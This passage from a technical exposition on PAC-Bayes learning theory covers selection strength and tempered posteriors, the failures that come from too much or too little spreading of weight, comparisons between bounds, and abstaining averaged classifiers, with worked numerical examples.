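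The size of the set limits how far these results apply. The bad example needs a number of members, m, that grows exponentially with n, with ln m at about 0.29n when the bad members have an error of 0.25. In the 2017 experiment, (ln m)/n was never above 0.04. Grünwald and Langford point out that the failure requires a set with infinite VC dimension, meaning that its members can label arbitrarily large groups of inputs in every possible way. No finite set has this property, so the problem disappears for a fixed finite set as data accumulate, but it can still matter at a particular sample size if the set is enormous.

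The other condition is that the noise flips one member's predictions at a constant rate to produce the labels. If so, learning with c = 1 eventually finds that member, but no sample size is large enough for all such problems at once. Zhu and Srebro show that the worst-case error across them stays above the attainable error, though it is at most 2L(1 − L), or 0.18 for L = 0.10. Grünwald and Langford argue that people routinely use Bayesian classification when the noise assumption is wrong, because they seldom know how the noise arises.

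### Translating c into selection strength

The posterior that minimizes Zhu and colleagues' objective also has exponential weights. If p is the randomized classifier's own error on the data, the selection strength is

λ = (1/c) × ln((1 − p)/p).

At p = 0.10, each extra mistake divides a member's weight by 9^(1/c). With c = 1, each mistake divides the weight by 9, which corresponds to λ ≈ 2.2. In the example with twenty tied members, 1,900 points and a validation error of 0.10, the posterior that minimizes the PAC-Bayes-λ bound has λ ≈ 0.30, or c ≈ 7.4, so an extra mistake reduces a member's weight by only about a quarter.

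For the randomized classifier's true error to reach the attainable error in every case, c must grow with n, but more slowly than n/log n. Zhu and colleagues' guarantee is best at about

c = √(n / (KL + log₂ n)),

where KL belongs to the good posterior that the learner hopes to match. The learner usually does not know this number, but any c proportional to √n gives nearly the same rate of convergence. For the same example, with a KL divergence of ln 100, or 6.6 bits, the formula gives c ≈ 10. The theorem leaves constant factors open, so 7.4 and 10 agree as well as one could expect.

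The agreement holds as n grows. When the number of mistakes is large compared with K = KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ), the λ that minimizes the PAC-Bayes-λ bound is close to √(2K/(np)). At p = 0.10, this corresponds to c ≈ 0.49√(n/K). K includes ½ ln n, so c follows the same √(n/(KL + log n)) pattern with a different constant. The table keeps the validation error at 0.10, the KL divergence at ln 100 and δ at 0.05.

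| Validation points | Best λ | Weight left after one extra mistake | Weight left if the error rate is one point higher | Equivalent c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 0.64 | 53% | 30% | 3.4 |
| 1,900 | 0.30 | 74% | 0.3% | 7.4 |
| 19,000 | 0.11 | 89% | below 10⁻⁹ | 20 |
| 190,000 | 0.04 | 96% | below 10⁻³¹ | 58 |

As data accumulate, the bound becomes more selective about real differences and less sensitive to the luck of individual points.

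A learner that minimizes the PAC-Bayes-λ bound avoids the failure above, except with the small probability δ that the bound is wrong. The bound it achieves is no higher than the bound for any fixed posterior, which approaches that posterior's true error as n grows.

Zhu and colleagues also interpret a larger c as a prior on the noise rate that favours high noise, and does so more strongly as n increases. The resulting weights are those of a Bayesian who believes that labels are wrong at a rate η with ln((1 − η)/η) = λ. For λ = 0.30, η is about 0.43, so the learner with an observed error of 0.10 weighs the evidence as if about 43% of the labels were wrong. A prior that does not change with n behaves like c = 1 in the limit.

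Statisticians call a similar adjustment tempering, or a power posterior. It raises the likelihood to a power before applying Bayes' rule. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) shows that the power can matter in small samples but has no meaningful effect on predictions in moderate to large ones, provided the posterior has concentrated. The same thing happens in the earlier example, where twenty members made 190 mistakes each and 1,980 made 228 each. The twenty best members hold 99.9% of the weight at λ = 0.30 and practically all of it at λ = 2.2, so the predictions are almost the same.

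Tempering matters when the set of models is large relative to the data and none of the models is right. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026) cites work on linear regression with wrong models in which tempered posteriors outperformed the standard posterior.

### Too much spreading

If λ shrinks as fast as 1/n, the learner never learns which members are good. Suppose there are two members, one with a true error of 0.10 and a prior weight of 0.1, and one with a true error of 0.30 and a prior weight of 0.9. With λ = 10/n, the good member makes about 0.2n fewer mistakes, which multiplies its relative weight by e² ≈ 7.4, not enough to overcome prior odds of nine to one. For any large n, the good member gets about 45% of the weight, and the randomized classifier has an error of about 0.21. The majority vote has an error of 0.30, because the poor member has more than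 half of the weight and decides every input.

Zhu and colleagues prove that this failure occurs in the worst case once c exceeds about 10n. If c grows faster than n, the posterior in an example like this approaches the prior, and the error approaches 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.28. The worst-case behaviour is unknown for c between n/log n and 10n.

### When the bound cannot tell the two apart

Minimizing the bound can also cause too much spreading at a particular sample size. In Thiemann and colleagues' example with two local minima, where δ = 0.25, one of about 2.7 million classifiers makes no mistakes on 200 points and the others make 20 each.

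Each of the others has a weight of e^(−20λ) relative to the perfect member, and there are about e^14.8 of them. The crowd and the perfect member therefore hold equal mass at λ = 14.8/20 = 0.74. Below that value the crowd dominates, and above it the perfect member does. The PAC-Bayes-λ bound has a minimum on either side:

| | Minimum near λ = 0.5 | Minimum near λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the perfect member | 0.8% | 99.5% |
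| Average validation error | 0.099 | 0.0005 |
| KL divergence | 0.07 | 14.7 |
| PAC-Bayes-λ bound | 0.196 | 0.195 |

Going from the spread posterior to the concentrated one removes almost all the mistakes, but the larger KL divergence cancels nearly all of that benefit in the bound. A learner that used the bound alone would have almost no reason to prefer either posterior.

However, the data are strong evidence for the perfect member. If every member had a true error of 0.1, the probability that even one of the 2.7 million made no mistakes on 200 points would be at most 0.2%. The perfect member is therefore very probably much better than the others, and spreading the weight over all the members would needlessly give the randomized classifier an error of about 0.1.

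Solved numerically, the PAC-Bayes-kl inequality gives a bound of about 0.177 for the spread posterior and 0.093 for the posterior with all its weight on the perfect member. The PAC-Bayes-λ bound misses this difference because it relies on a version of Pinsker's inequality that is loose when the validation error is close to zero. A learner that finds several minima should therefore use the tighter bound to choose among them.

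### Averages that can abstain

Spreading can also help in a way that the error of a random draw does not capture. Freund, Mansour and Schapire (2004), in *Generalization Bounds for Averaged Classifiers*, studied a weighted vote over two labels, +1 and −1, that may decline to predict. The weights are exponential, and for each input x the learner computes the log ratio

ℓ̂(x) = (1/(λn)) × ln(weight of the members that predict +1 / weight of the members that predict −1).

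The learner predicts +1 if ℓ̂(x) is above a threshold Δ, predicts −1 if it is below −Δ, and otherwise abstains. When λn is large, ℓ̂(x) is roughly the lowest validation error among members that predict −1 minus the lowest among members that predict +1. The learner therefore abstains when a member nearly as good as the best one disagrees with it on x.

The log ratio is much more stable than the choice of the winner. Replacing one validation point can change which member makes the fewest mistakes, which changes the prediction on every input where the old and new winners differ. The same replacement moves ℓ̂(x) by at most 2/n, however many members there are. Freund and colleagues compare ℓ̂(x) with ℓ(x), the same log ratio calculated from the members' true errors. For any fixed input and any t > 0, the probability that ℓ̂(x) is below ℓ(x) by 2t + λ/8 or more is at most 2exp(−2t²n), and the same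 bound holds for the probability that it is above ℓ(x) by that much. The bound does not depend on the number of members, m, because the proof needs no union bound over them.

To turn this into a guarantee for predictions, set

Δ = 2√(ln(√2/δ)/n) + λ/8.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data, the learner makes a prediction that differs from the sign of ℓ(x) on at most a fraction δ of inputs. With 1,900 data points, λ = 0.30 and δ = 0.05, the threshold is about 0.12, so the learner would abstain if a dissenting member were within about 12 percentage points of the best. With 190,000 data points and λ = 0.04, the threshold falls to about 1.3 percentage points. The theorem assumes that λ is fixed in advance. A version that lets the learner choose λ afterwards depends on m only through ln ln m, but it raises the threshold in the second example to about 7 percentage points.

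Agreeing with the sign of ℓ(x) is only useful if that sign is usually right. Let ε be the true error of the best member, and choose λ = ln(8m)/n^(1/2+θ) for some θ between 0 and 1/2. Up to logarithmic factors, Freund and colleagues then prove the following:

- **Mistakes:** the learner predicts a wrong label on at most about 2ε + 1/n^(1/2−θ) + δ of inputs, with no dependence on m.
- **Abstentions:** for large enough n, the learner abstains on at most about 5ε + ln m/n^(1/2−θ) of inputs.

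With the averaging learner, a larger set leads to more abstentions rather than more mistakes. In the student-ID example, where the set contains every possible rule, the learner abstains on every student it has not seen, because for each rule that predicts an even birthday, another with the same record predicts an odd one. It avoids overfitting but learns nothing about those students.

The selection strength in this result shrinks slightly faster than 1/√n. Freund and colleagues note that, for a given difference in quality, Bayesian weights fall like e^(−n), while theirs fall roughly like e^(−√n). They say they chose this slower rate to make the average more stable as data accumulate. Zhu and colleagues arrived at the same √n scaling 22 years later by asking when the randomized classifier stops overfitting.

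The abstention guarantee is very loose at ordinary sample sizes. With 2,000 members and δ = 0.05, it does not apply below about 20,000 points, and it takes about 50 million points to bring the limit down to 5ε plus ten percentage points. Abstaining does not depend on the correct label, so the learner can count how often it happens on unlabelled inputs, which is a better guide in practice.

The factor of two in the mistake guarantee is unavoidable, because slightly more than half of the members may err on the same inputs. But averaging can do much better than the best member. Freund and colleagues give an example in which one member has an error of 1/8 and many others have an error of 1/4, with three quarters of those others right on every input. Even with λ = 1/n, which gives the better member hardly any extra weight, the vote is always right. A randomized classifier with the same weights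 would have an error of almost 1/4, so this λ is far too small for the random draw, though it is ideal for the vote.

Abstaining also does not protect against every kind of error. If one of 100 members has a true error of 0.10 and the others are all above 0.20, a few hundred points are enough for the best member to outweigh the rest. The learner then follows it on every input and never abstains, although it is wrong 10% of the time. The log ratio measures uncertainty about which member is best, and a learner can be sure of that even when the labels are hard to predict.
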